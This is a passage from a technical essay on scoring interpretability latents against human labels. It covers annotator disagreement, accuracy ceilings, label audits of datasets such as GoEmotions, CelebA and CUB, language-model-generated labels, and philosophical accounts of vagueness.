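| 607 scenes with $p = 0$, 212 with $p = 1$, 181 with $p = 0.54$ | 91.7% |
| 600 with $p = 0$, 200 with $p = 1$, 100 with $p = 0.7$, 100 with $p = 0.4$ | 93.0% |
| 681 with $p = 0.03$, 319 with $p = 0.91$ | 95.2% |

No statistical method can distinguish these populations from three labels per scene, however many scenes there are. Any method that reports a single figure relies on an assumption about the spread. A fourth label would help somewhat, because about 67 of every 1,000 scenes would split two-two in the first population, 61 in the second and 16 in the third. Telling the first two apart would still take thousands of scenes. The correlation ceiling is the same in all three populations.

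### How far the ceiling moved for GoEmotions

Inoshita measured how much this matters on real labels from GoEmotions, which has about 58,000 texts but an average of only 3.41 annotators per text. For the main analysis, Inoshita merged the 27 emotions and "neutral" into seven classes and asked how much of a public classifier's error comes from disagreement that no classifier could predict. The classifier matched the answer of one randomly chosen annotator 61.2% of the time.

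The estimates came from four methods. The first used the observed shares unchanged, and the second corrected them for careless annotators. The third was an empirical Bayes method that allowed for groups of nearly unanimous texts and a group of contested ones. The fourth, called NSB after its inventors' initials, starts by assuming that all levels of uncertainty are about equally likely, so it gives high estimates of disagreement when there are few labels.

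| Method | Lowest possible error | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Observed shares, corrected for carelessness | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Observed shares | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| Empirical Bayes | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| NSB | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The same classifier is 19 points below the ceiling by one method and slightly above it by another. The estimates also vary widely for the yes-or-no question an auditor would ask about a latent, which is whether a text expresses a given emotion. Averaged over all 28 labels, the lowest possible error is estimated at 2.7% from the observed shares, 3.7% by empirical Bayes and 11.2% by NSB.

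In a simulation with three labels per text and a true minimum error of 26.1%, estimates from the observed shares were about 7 points too low, and those from NSB were about 6 points too high. Both methods' 95% confidence intervals excluded the true value in all 100 simulated datasets, because these intervals reflect random variation in which texts are sampled but not the method's bias. The range between the two methods' estimates contained the true value every time. Empirical Bayes was almost unbiased, but the simulated texts came from the kind of population it assumes.

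In response, Inoshita proposes that researchers say disagreement accounts for at least a given part of a classifier's error only if the claim holds under the most cautious method, at the cautious end of the confidence interval, and for two different groupings of the emotions. Here the most cautious method, which corrects the observed shares for carelessness, gives the lowest estimate of unavoidable error. With separate annotators for the ceiling and the score, that estimate was 15.0%, or 39% of the classifier's 38.8% error. Other settings of the correction and other random divisions of the annotators lowered the fraction to about 34%. Empirical Bayes and NSB gave the highest fractions, between 90% and 103%.

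Inoshita's results support only the claim that at least about 33% of this classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible. Even that is slightly too strong, since the lowest estimate was 33.75% and its confidence interval would probably reach a little below 33%. The finding rules out removing nearly all of the error with a better model, but it doesn't settle whether there is much room for improvement or none.

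### A ceiling belongs to particular people and instructions

Every ceiling depends on the annotators, the guideline, the context and the allowed answers, because $p$ does. When Inoshita merged the seven emotion classes into four, the minimum error calculated from the observed shares fell from 25.8% to 22.7%, with the same texts and annotators. The ceiling describes how well these annotators' answers can be predicted from the text, not how well the writer's emotion can be known. A model that also sees the surrounding conversation could therefore beat a ceiling estimated from people who saw only the text, without refuting it.

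Ushio and colleagues describe a case in which the context changed unnoticed. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, and a later project, CIFAR-10H, collected around 50 new labels for each of 10,000 of them. When researchers used these labels to estimate the lowest possible error at telling animals from vehicles, the estimate was higher than the 0.05% error of an existing model. Having too few labels per photograph can't explain this, because it makes the estimate too low.

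The model was scored against the original CIFAR-10 labels, which came from searching for full-size photographs by class name before shrinking them. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure. The limit that the model had beaten therefore applied to the CIFAR-10H labels, not to the original ones. Isotonic calibration against the original labels brought the estimate down to a plausible level. This assumes that shrinking the photographs made them harder to label without changing which were harder than others.

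### Telling slips from lasting disagreement

When annotators split 70–30 on a scene, some of the noes may be slips. If the latent is scored against raw labels, the ceiling should account for slips, because they lower the latent's score too. But an auditor may want to know how much disagreement would remain if everyone answered as they usually would. To estimate that, she needs more than one answer from the same person.

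Such repeat labels are rare. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 publications on language processing and found only 56 that reported how consistent annotators were with themselves. In their own experiment, 16 crowdworkers labeled 200 texts from four tasks and labeled them again two weeks later. They changed their own answers 25.8% of the time, while two different people disagreed 33.3% of the time. By the rough method used earlier for the Chicago students, this inconsistency would account for over three quarters of the disagreement between people, compared with two fifths for the students. The experiment used texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so ordinary texts should produce more consistent answers.

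Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two figures together to identify the cause of disagreement. If people disagreed with each other but stuck to their own answers, that would suggest a subjective question. If they also contradicted themselves, that would suggest an ambiguous or difficult one. But when two specialists sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories had no significant relationship with either figure. This was a weak test, because the specialists barely agreed with each other on some tasks (kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47). Repeat labels are also hard to time, since people may remember their first answer after an hour and may have changed their minds after a year.

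*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses repeat labels to correct the label distribution. The goal is to recover each annotator's primary label, the answer she would give most often if she judged the same item afresh many times. For a yes-or-no question, the method has three steps.

1. Group the items by how evenly annotators split on them, and find how often people in each group contradict themselves. Call this rate $r$.
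2. Work out the chance $f$ that any one answer differs from the primary label. Two answers from one person differ if exactly one of them is a departure, so $r = 2f(1-f)$, which gives $f = (1-\sqrt{1-2r})/2$.
3. Correct the observed share $p$ to $p^* = (p-f)/(1-2f)$, and set it to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

In a large dataset of online comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments where 55 to 60% had chosen the same answer. This makes $f$ about 0.18 and turns a 60–40 split into 65–35. (Gordon and colleagues print 54% and 28% for this example and count the remaining 18% as departures, which leaves nearly the same ratio.)

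A system that always gives the majority answer for these comments had an AUROC of 0.70 against individual raw labels and 0.73 against the corrected ones. Gordon and colleagues present 0.73 as the best that any classifier could do. Giving the majority answer does maximize accuracy, but a latent that ranks the comments by $p^*$ would have a higher AUROC.

The correction is uncertain. When there are no repeat labels, Gordon and colleagues predict each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators and count wrong predictions as departures. For web pages rated for adult content, this method gave an $f$ of 0.23, compared with 0.05 from repeat labels. They also tested the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had judged the same comment at least three times. It brought the estimated accuracy about 27% closer to the figure based on each person's most common answer, so most of the gap remained.

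The bigger difficulty for vague concepts is the method's assumption that departures from the primary label should be removed. If every annotator wavers on a scene and says yes 60% of the time, then $r = 0.48$ and $f = 0.4$, and the method turns a 60–40 split into a unanimous yes. If 60% of people always said yes and the others always said no, the method would leave the split at 60–40. The deconvolution keeps lasting differences between people but removes hesitation, which may be the clearest sign of a borderline case. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a fact checker who changes her answer may not have made a mistake and might accept either answer.

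Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate more sources of variation. Dawid and Skene's older model assumes a hidden true label for each item, but this framework also allows annotators to have their own. The answer of annotator $i$ to item $j$ on occasion $t$ depends on

$$\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\quad \beta_j,\quad \rho_i,\quad \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the shared reading of item $j$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s lasting departure from it. The other terms are the item's difficulty for everyone ($\beta_j$), the annotator's general habits ($\rho_i$) and temporary influences such as tiredness ($\sigma_{ijt}$).

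Chew and colleagues tried the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged whether each answer and explanation, including their own, made sense. Chew and colleagues modeled the chance that an annotator accepted an answer. On the model's scale, the standard deviation was 1.08 for annotators' strictness and 0.97 for differences between items. Particular pairs of annotators also understood each other better or worse than their general habits would predict, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual readings describe this task better than a single truth.

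The evidence for that is weak. Items varied almost as much as judges, and four judges are too few to measure how much judges vary. Judges can also differ in strictness while reading the sentences the same way. More generally, the framework assumes that the study design can separate its terms. With one answer per person and item, it can't distinguish a lasting personal reading from a moment's inattention.

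### Reporting the score and the ceiling

A report should give the raw score first, along with how the labels were made, because readers can't recover the raw score from a ratio. It should then give the ceiling for the same kind of label, as a range across estimation methods. Many researchers then divide the score by the ceiling. In the auditor's 1,000 scenes, an ideal latent matches a new annotator 93% of the time. If she divides that score by the ceiling, she gets 0.97 with the ceiling from observed shares and 1.02 with the one from held-back annotators.

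A value above 1 may arise because the estimated ceiling is too low, as here, or describes other labels, as with CIFAR-10H. The score may also be high by luck, or because the latent matches the habits of the particular annotators who scored it. A value above 1 therefore doesn't mean that the latent captures the concept better than people do, and Inoshita likewise treats any such value as a warning sign.

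Dividing by the ceiling also makes poor latents look better than they are. A latent that never fires is right on 69% of the 1,000 scenes, so with a ceiling of 93% it scores 0.69/0.93, or 0.74. As with F1 earlier, it is more informative to report how much of the gap between this baseline and the ceiling a latent closes. A latent with 88% accuracy closes between 72% of the gap, if the ceiling is 95.5%, and 85%, if it is 91.4%.

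Clear and borderline scenes need separate scores because the clear ones dominate the average. Some researchers drop the contested items, which raises the score, but Gordon and colleagues object that a system will still encounter such items in use. The latent must be scored against labels from annotators who did not sort the scenes. Suppose three people label 1,000 scenes, agreeing on 865 and splitting on 135. Against a fourth person's labels, an ideal latent is right on about 97% of the first group and 65% of the second. Against the labels of one of the original three, it is right on only 55% of the split scenes, because the auditor selected scenes on which one of those three had gone against the majority.

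About 65 of the scenes in the unanimous group are also borderline, and three people happened to agree on them. The 135 split scenes are a small sample. Always saying yes would be right on 54% of them, only 11 points below the ideal latent's score, and that score would vary by about 4 points from one set of labels to the next. The auditor would need about 540 split scenes to halve that variation.

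## How reliable are the human labels that latents have been tested against?

To estimate a ceiling, an auditor needs several people's answers for the same items. The public datasets that researchers use to test latents often include only one answer per item. Most of the evidence about how reliable these labels are comes from audits in which other people re-examined some of the images.

### The human check in Network Dissection

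*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first version of the IoU test described earlier. It used the concept with the highest IoU as the latent's description. The paper included a human check of these descriptions, but not of the labels.

Most of the labels came from five existing collections, which marked objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel but labeled textures and scenes only for whole images. The eleven color labels were computed for each pixel using earlier research on how people name colors. Scene concepts had an average of only 38 example images each, compared with 491 for objects.

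Bau and colleagues checked whether the descriptions made sense by showing online raters 15 images with the patches that activated a latent most, and asking whether a phrase described most of the patches. For comparison, they used phrases that people had written for the same latents in an earlier study. They kept only the latents whose human-written phrase one group of raters accepted, then had a second group judge those phrases again.

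| Layer of the network | Latents kept | Human descriptions accepted by the second group | Automatic descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Over all 882 latents, that is about 83% for the human descriptions and 58% for the automatic ones. The gap is widest in the first layer, where the dataset had too few colors and textures to describe what the latents responded to. Sometimes both descriptions were reasonable but had different consequences. For one latent in layer 4, the automatic description was "crosswalk" and the human one was "horizontal lines".

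The figures of 76% to 91% are not an upper limit. Raters had already accepted every human description once, so the figures leave out the latents that people found hard to describe. Raters could also accept a good automatic description more often than the human one. And because raters saw only the patches with the highest activations, a description could pass even if the latent missed most examples of the concept. The check also didn't test whether the outlines in the dataset were right.

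### Face attributes that people can't agree on

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labeled yes or no for 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "pointy nose". Its creators said only that a professional labeling company had produced the labels. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 of the images. The two labelers agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 of the 40 attributes. For high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face, they agreed about half the time, the rate expected from coin tosses.

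Some disagreements were about wording. The two annotators differed on eyeglasses for only three images, all showing people with their glasses pushed up onto their heads.

Percentage agreement overstates reliability for rare attributes, because annotators who mostly answer no will often agree by chance. The annotators agreed on 98.2% of images for "bald" and 85.9% for "smiling". In the CelebA images for which Wu and colleagues give counts, about 3% are labelled "bald" and half are labelled "smiling". If the annotators said yes at those rates, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.69 for "bald" and 0.72 for "smiling", so the "bald" labels would be no more reliable than the "smiling" labels.

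An attribute can be meaningful even if two people agree on it no more often than two coin tosses would. Suppose they rank faces by their cheekbones in exactly the same order, but one says yes to the top quarter and the other to the top three quarters, so they disagree on half the faces. A latent that follows the shared order would have a perfect AUROC against either person's labels.

Wu and colleagues also searched CelebA for duplicate photographs. They found candidates with a face-recognition program and checked them by eye, which left 5,068 pairs. The labels contradicted each other on 10 pairs for eyeglasses and on 860 for pointy nose. For each attribute, they divided the number of contradictions by the number that random labels would produce. This is the ratio $D_o/D_e$ from Krippendorff's alpha, so subtracting it from 1 gives an alpha for the duplicates.

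| Attribute | Agreement between two new annotators | Duplicates with the same label | Alpha for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones | 48.8% | 93.2% | 0.86 |
| Pointy nose | 51.0% | 83.0% | 0.58 |
| Oval face | 53.4% | 89.4% | 0.71 |
| Smiling | 85.9% | 96.1% | 0.92 |
| Mouth slightly open | 98.3% | 96.5% | 0.93 |
| Eyeglasses | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.98 |

The top row is the most worrying for anyone testing a latent. CelebA's labels for high cheekbones are fairly stable across copies of a photograph, but two new people couldn't agree on the attribute at all. The company may have followed a rule that these two people didn't share, or the same worker may have labeled both copies. Either way, a latent could match CelebA's "high cheekbones" labels well and still fail to match anyone else's.

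"Mouth slightly open" has the opposite problem, because people agree on it but many of the labels are wrong. For the 12 most consistent attributes, Wu and colleagues took at least 500 images with each label and had two people settle on the correct answer. For "mouth slightly open", 20.9% of the "false" labels were wrong but only 1.6% of the "true" ones. (The paper's abstract gives these rates the wrong way round. Its table and the correction work that followed agree on the order given here.)

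The error rates allow a rough estimate of how a latent would score if it always gave the answer the two people settled on. The estimate assumes each label is as common in the whole collection as among the duplicates.

| Attribute | "True" labels that are wrong | "False" labels that are wrong | Accuracy of a correct latent | Its F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% | 99.4% | 0.94 |
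| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% | 88.5% | 0.89 |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% | 98.3% | 0.67 |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% | 95.4% | 0.54 |

A latent with an F1 of 0.54 for "goatee" would normally look like a poor match, even though here it makes no mistakes. The problem doesn't show up in accuracy because goatees are rare.

Some of these errors come from ambiguity or missing information rather than carelessness. Wu and colleagues rejected 55.8% of the "wearing necklace" labels, but they looked only at cropped faces, and the company may have seen the whole photograph. Short stubble makes beards and goatees ambiguous. When the researchers corrected the labels for "mouth slightly open", they first had to decide that a mouth holding a straw or a cigarette counts as open. They also dropped 166 images and gave another 797 a third answer, "information not visible", which a yes-or-no label can't record,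 for cases such as a singer with a microphone in front of her mouth.

An earlier audit, in *MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020), got different results. Three evaluators judged 50 "true" and 50 "false" images per attribute, and 85% of CelebA's labels matched their judgments. They rejected 3 of 50 "goatee" labels (6%), whereas Wu and colleagues rejected 287 of 500 (57%), and chance can't explain that difference. For "mouth slightly open", the evaluators' precision and recall figures imply that about 12% of the "true" labels and 8% of the "false" ones were wrong, whereas Wu and colleagues found a higher error rate among the "false" labels. The evaluators also confirmed 88% of the labels for high cheekbones.

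Anyone who wants to subtract label error from a latent's score would therefore get very different results depending on which audit of the labels they used. Terhörst and colleagues warn that their figures reflect three people's subjective opinions and are only indicators.

### Birds that inherit their species' attributes

CUB is a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators described each bird under 28 headings, such as wing color and beak shape. Researchers convert these descriptions into about 312 yes-or-no attributes. For each heading, the annotators also marked whether they were guessing, probably right or definitely right.

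Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* that these marks are hard to turn into probabilities. An annotator who marks "probably" for beak shape may be torn between "dagger" and "pointed" but certain that the beak isn't rounded, or she may be unsure about every option. Collins and colleagues worked with models that first predict a bird's attributes and then use them to predict its species, so that a person can correct the attributes. The number they chose for "probably" sometimes changed the models' accuracy dramatically.

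Many researchers avoid the problem by labeling species rather than individual birds. Following Koh and colleagues (2020), they keep 112 of the attributes and give every bird the attributes that most annotations for its species include. This removes many annotation errors, but also real differences between photographs. Suppose a species has 60 photographs and annotators see a striped breast in 42 of them. In the other 18, the bird is young or has its back to the camera. All 60 photographs are now labeled "striped breast". A latent that fires exactly when the stripes are visible is scored as missing 18 photographs, while a latent that recognizes the species and ignores the stripes gets a perfect score.

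The labels also don't record disagreement, since they depend only on the species. The highest possible accuracy against them is therefore 100%, however much people disagreed about the photographs.

Collins and colleagues collected new labels, called CUB-S, to record annotators' doubt directly. They asked 89 online participants to describe two birds each under all 28 headings, which gave 4,984 answers. Participants picked the options they found plausible and set a probability for each by dragging a bar. Models had misclassified about half the photographs, so these birds were probably harder to describe than usual.

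Participants tended to give unlikely attributes too little probability and likely ones too much. They often answered 0 or 100, perhaps to save effort, and many left the bar at 50, where it started. They also gave substantial probability to attributes that the usual reduction to 112 attributes discards. They had little trouble with eye color but did have trouble with upper-body colors and the bird's size.

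These results show that an annotator's stated probability can't simply replace $p$. But Collins and colleagues judged the participants against the average CUB labels for the species, so a participant who correctly described an unusual bird would look badly calibrated. They stress that these averages are not a definitive reference. A better reference would need many people's answers for each photograph, and the original CUB data can't be used to tell who disagreed with whom, because it doesn't record which annotator gave which answer.

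### Sparse autoencoders tested on birds and street scenes

In June 2026, Klotz and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on CUB and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2.

They build the group of latents that stands for an attribute in steps.

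1. Pick the latent that best matches the attribute's labels.
2. Set aside the positive images on which it fires, and pick the latent that best matches the ones that remain.
3. Stop when another latent no longer raises the group's F1, or when the group has three members.

In the first two steps, Klotz and colleagues recommend a version of F1 that penalizes false positives more than false negatives:

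$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,\text{TP}}{1.25\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + 0.25\,\text{FN}}$$

For example, suppose ten birds have a striped belly. One latent fires on only six of them, and another fires on all ten and on five other birds. The second has the higher F1 (0.80 against 0.75), but adding more latents cannot remove its five false positives. The first has the higher $F_{0.5}$ (0.88 against 0.71). If a third latent fires on the remaining four striped birds and one other bird, the first and third together have an F1 of 0.95.

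Groups built this way matched the labels better than single latents for all four types of autoencoder. Adding the latents with the best individual scores worked badly. For one autoencoder with 256 latents on COCO, ten latents chosen that way scored 0.08 above an untrained autoencoder, compared with 0.34 for the stepwise method. When Klotz and colleagues allowed groups of up to 20 latents on CUB, half the attributes needed five or fewer.

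For the study's second test, the one with edited images, an image generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. The group for "spotted" should then start firing and the group for "solid" should stop. For each pair of images, the researchers subtract the group's state before the edit (1 for firing, 0 for not) from its state afterwards. The score is

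$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change over all pairs. A perfect set of groups would score 2 on the birds. The maximum for the scenes is 1, since nothing was added to them.

The score fell to nearly zero for untrained autoencoders, as it should. It also flagged matches that F1 alone would have accepted. For one type of autoencoder on CUB, the match with the labels improved as the number of latents grew to 2,048, but the response to edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. On the birds, across all the autoencoders, a better match with the labels went with a better response to edits. On the scenes, the relationship was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents.

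The edited images reduce the dependence on labels because the researchers know what they asked the generator to change. But the researchers still choose the groups by matching labels, and people still have to judge whether each edit worked. Klotz and colleagues kept 2,933 of 3,063 edited birds and 2,534 of 9,000 edited scenes. They reviewed every scene they kept, but only the birds that an automatic check had flagged. When they re-examined a sample of unflagged birds without knowing their status, they rejected 10.7%, so even a perfect latent would probably score below 2.

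An example from Klotz and colleagues shows how a wrong label can make latents look worse than they are. Of the four images that most strongly activated the group of latents for "striped breast", one showed a striped bird that was plainly mislabelled. In another example, the label was right but the latents were too coarse, and three of the top four birds for "orange upperparts" were orange underneath. Both problems lower the F1 in the same way. Klotz and colleagues write that the quality of a match is "directly bounded by annotation quality and granularity".

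They don't estimate that bound or report how well people agree on either set of labels, which makes one of their results hard to interpret. The latents matched COCO's labels much better than CUB's, which the researchers attribute to COCO's smaller set of more distinct concepts. People may also label horses more reliably than plumage. Estimating the bound for each dataset would help separate the two explanations.

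### Why a trained probe doesn't give the human ceiling

Klotz and colleagues do use linear probes as an upper reference line. A linear probe is a simple classifier, here a logistic regression, that learns to predict each attribute's labels from all of the vision model's outputs. All four types of autoencoder scored well below the probes on CUB. The gap suggests the model's outputs contain attribute information that small groups of latents don't capture.

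The probe can score below the human ceiling because its only input is the vision model's outputs. If those outputs don't distinguish an orange back from an orange belly, the probe can't either, even if every annotator can. The probe also loses some F1 if it uses a probability threshold of 0.5, since the best threshold for F1 is usually lower.

The probe can also score above the ceiling for new annotators, because it learns the habits of the annotators whose labels it trains on. One of the earlier annotators went by whether the pedestrian was looking at the road. A probe trained on her labels could match her on every scene, although no latent can match new annotators on more than 93% of scenes.

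Something like this seems to happen with CelebA. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained an image classifier on CelebA's labels, and it matched the labels of the validation images 91.7% of the time, averaged over the attributes. The two annotators in Wu and colleagues' study agreed only 82.3% of the time on average. If those two are typical, the formula given earlier puts the accuracy ceiling for new annotators at 90.2% or less. The most likely explanation for the classifier's higher score is that it learned the labeling company's conventions. These conventions matter most for attributes that come in degrees. Zhang and colleagues found that, for these attributes, the classifier's boundary between yes and no runs through a region with many faces. A slightly different convention would therefore change many labels.

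So the gap between a latent and the probe shows how much information the latent lacks that a classifier could extract from the model, but not how much of the remaining error comes from annotator disagreement.

### Labels from a language model

Human labels are expensive, and an autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers increasingly use a language model to produce the labels. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* for an autoencoder with 65,536 latents trained on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. To describe a latent, they give a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and have it summarize what the activating phrases have in common. They also use a language model to judge whether a text has a given property.

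Jiang and colleagues also tested the descriptions on text with known differences, using film summaries from different genres and a model's answers to the same questions in different tones. GPT-5 compared each known difference with the descriptions of the five latents that differed most between the collections, giving 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The averages were 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the latents can recover known differences, but these averages don't show how far people would agree with GPT-5's ratings.

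If a language model answers each question only once, there is no disagreement to measure, so its labels look perfectly reliable. Suppose a model labels only 200 of the 1,000 pedestrian scenes "about to cross", the ones where everyone agrees on that label. A latent that fires on exactly those scenes matches the model on 100% of scenes, while one that also fires on the scenes with $p = 0.7$ matches it on only 90%. Against people's answers, the first latent scores 89% and the second 93%, so an auditor who relied on the model's labels would choose the worse latent and believe it was perfect.

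Using language models both to write the description and to check it adds another risk. If both models take "about to cross" to mean "standing near a crossing", the description will pass and nobody will notice the mistake. Nakamura and colleagues found that models agree with trained coders about as well as the coders agree with each other. This is reassuring on average, but the models could still misread a particular concept in the same way.

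Labels from a model can also look better than human ones because the model skips the hard cases. Terhörst and colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA and a second face collection, then used them to label 3.3 million new photographs. They ran each classifier 100 times with random parts of the network switched off, and left an attribute undefined if the answers were too uncertain or varied too much. This removed 20% of the labels. Their three evaluators agreed with 91% of the labels that remained, compared with 85% for CelebA's own. For "attractive", agreement rose from 81% to 100%. People still disagree about who is attractive, but the new labels mostly leave out the faces they would argue about. A latent tested on these labels would get no credit or blame for how it handles those faces.

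An auditor can check for these problems by having several people label a random sample of the items, including those the model skipped, without seeing the model's answers. She can then treat the model as one more annotator and measure how often it matches each person. The people's answers also let her estimate the human ceiling, which she can't do with any number of model labels.

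## Should a latent be scored against a single yes-or-no label?

An auditor with several people's answers for each scene still has to decide what the latent should match. Most tests use a crisp label, which is a single yes or no per scene. That label can come from four sources.

| Who or what decides | What a high score shows |
|---|---|
| One annotator | The latent predicts her answers, including her habits and slips |
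| A majority vote | The latent fires where most people in this population would say yes |
| An expert's ruling | The latent predicts this expert |
| A written rule that settles borderline cases by decision | The latent follows the rule |

An expert can correct careless mistakes and may know facts that other annotators don't, such as that a whale is a mammal. But on a borderline scene, there may be no further fact for her to know, and experts can disagree too, as Nakamura and colleagues' specialists did.

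The choice of label can determine which latent looks best. Of the 1,000 scenes from earlier, 600 are clear noes, 200 are clear yeses, 100 are scenes where 70% of people would say yes, and 100 are scenes where 40% would. A narrow latent fires only on the clear yeses. A middle one also fires on the 70% scenes, and a wide one fires on the 40% scenes as well. The table shows each latent's accuracy.

| Label | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
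|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator per scene | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Strict rule: yes only if everyone would say yes | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Cautious rule: yes if anyone would say yes | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Clear scenes only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each latent gets a perfect score under one of the rules, so "100% accurate" means little unless the researcher says who or what decided which cases the concept covers.

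### The case for crisp labels

An auditor who can collect 3,000 yes-or-no answers can label 3,000 scenes once or 1,000 scenes three times. To estimate how often a latent matches a random annotator, she should label 3,000 scenes once, because new scenes add more information than repeat answers. But she can't use the same labels to estimate the ceiling that annotator disagreement puts on that match rate.

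Yes-or-no labels also make studies comparable. Two latents scored on the same public labels are scored against the same mistakes, although a latent whose activations match the labelers' quirks has an advantage.

Many uses need a yes-or-no decision, but this is a weaker reason for using a yes-or-no label than it seems. A car either brakes or doesn't, but the right moment to brake depends on the chance of a collision and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Neither has to change at the point where most people start to say "about to cross".

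The best argument for using a single label is that much annotator disagreement is error. Agreement rose sharply when Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one codebook. A researcher who had treated the original disagreement as part of the concept would have mistaken the effect of a badly worded question for vagueness in the concept.

### Repairing wrong labels

Some recent work on concept bottleneck models takes this argument further and treats wrong concept labels as noise that training should be robust to. Collins and colleagues used this kind of model to identify a bird's species from its predicted attributes.

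Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, found that wrong concept labels could lower performance by as much as 25%. Careful annotation doesn't fully prevent wrong labels, because training usually crops images at random, and an image labeled "orange beak" keeps that label even when the crop removes the beak.

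Their remedy changes how strongly each label affects the model. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Ordinary training pushes the prediction toward that label with strength $1-q$. The new method draws an answer from the model's own predictions and assumes only that the recorded label is better than the drawn one. If the two match, it makes no change. They differ with probability $1-q$, so the average push is $(1-q)^2$. When $q$ is 0.6, this reduces the push from 0.4 to 0.16. The method outperformed ordinary training on three real datasets, with and without added noise.

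The analysis behind the method assumes that every image has exactly one correct set of concept labels, and it counts subjective labeling as noise, along with fatigue. That is reasonable when a beak has been cropped out of the picture, because a correct label still exists, but a borderline case may not have one. Suppose 70% of the labels for a certain kind of scene are yes. Ordinary training would settle on a prediction of 0.70. Under the simplified formula, the new method settles where $0.7(1-y)^2 = 0.3y^2$, which gives $y = 0.60$. This prediction still rounds to yes, but it no longer matches the share of people who say yes.

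Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use labels produced by other models. A language model lists features that should help to recognize a class, such as goldfish, and an object detector gives each feature a confidence score in each image. The method keeps every feature whose score exceeds a cutoff. It sets the cutoff using separate images, so that the kept features meet targets for how well they fit the image's class, how fully they cover the listed features and how little they repeat one another.

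The method mathematically guarantees that the targets hold on average for similar images. But none of the targets measures whether a person would say the feature is present. The final labels are also binary, so a fin that the detector partly recognized gets the same 0 as a fin that is clearly absent.

### If there is a sharp boundary that nobody can find

Whether a borderline scene has a correct yes-or-no label is a philosophical question. According to epistemicism, it does. In *Précis of "Vagueness"*, a summary of his 1994 book, Williamson (1997) holds that a statement about a borderline case is true or false, but we cannot know which. He argues that if someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, there is one grain whose removal turns the heap into a non-heap.

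In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson explains why nobody can find such a boundary. Suppose Jack is only just bald. People could easily have used "bald" very slightly more strictly without any speaker noticing. "Jack is bald" would then have been false, but someone who says it now would probably still have said it. She is therefore right by luck, which Williamson doesn't count as knowledge.

If he is right, a crisp label is the correct target, but nobody can know the correct label for every scene. Suppose the 1,000 scenes are ordered from those where everyone says yes to those where nobody does, and the true boundary for "about to cross" is a single point in that order. The middle latent is then between 90% and 100% accurate, depending on where in the borderline region the boundary falls. More labels can't narrow that range, because they show what people say, not who is right. Even if a latent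 matched the boundary exactly, the auditor couldn't know it, because she could then use the latent to find the boundary.

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, his critique of epistemicism, explains that epistemicists think the line between bald and not bald is completely sharp. They reject the common picture of a vague concept as a shadow with a blurred edge. The main objection to epistemicism is that words get their meaning from how people use them, and nothing in how people use "heap" seems to pick out one grain as the boundary.

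Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, replies that understanding a statement isn't enough to tell whether it is true. Usage could fix a word's boundary in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. This reply shows that a hidden boundary is possible, but it gives little reason to believe in one. The argument for epistemicism is that it keeps ordinary logic, in which every statement is true or false, but that doesn't help an auditor decide how to label a scene.

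### If truth requires every admissible boundary

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, sets out the rival account, supervaluationism, on which vagueness is a gap in a word's meaning that people could fill in various ways. A way of filling it is admissible if it respects the clear cases and the word's connections with other words. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the language completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If Herbert is borderline bald, "Herbert is bald" is neither true nor false.

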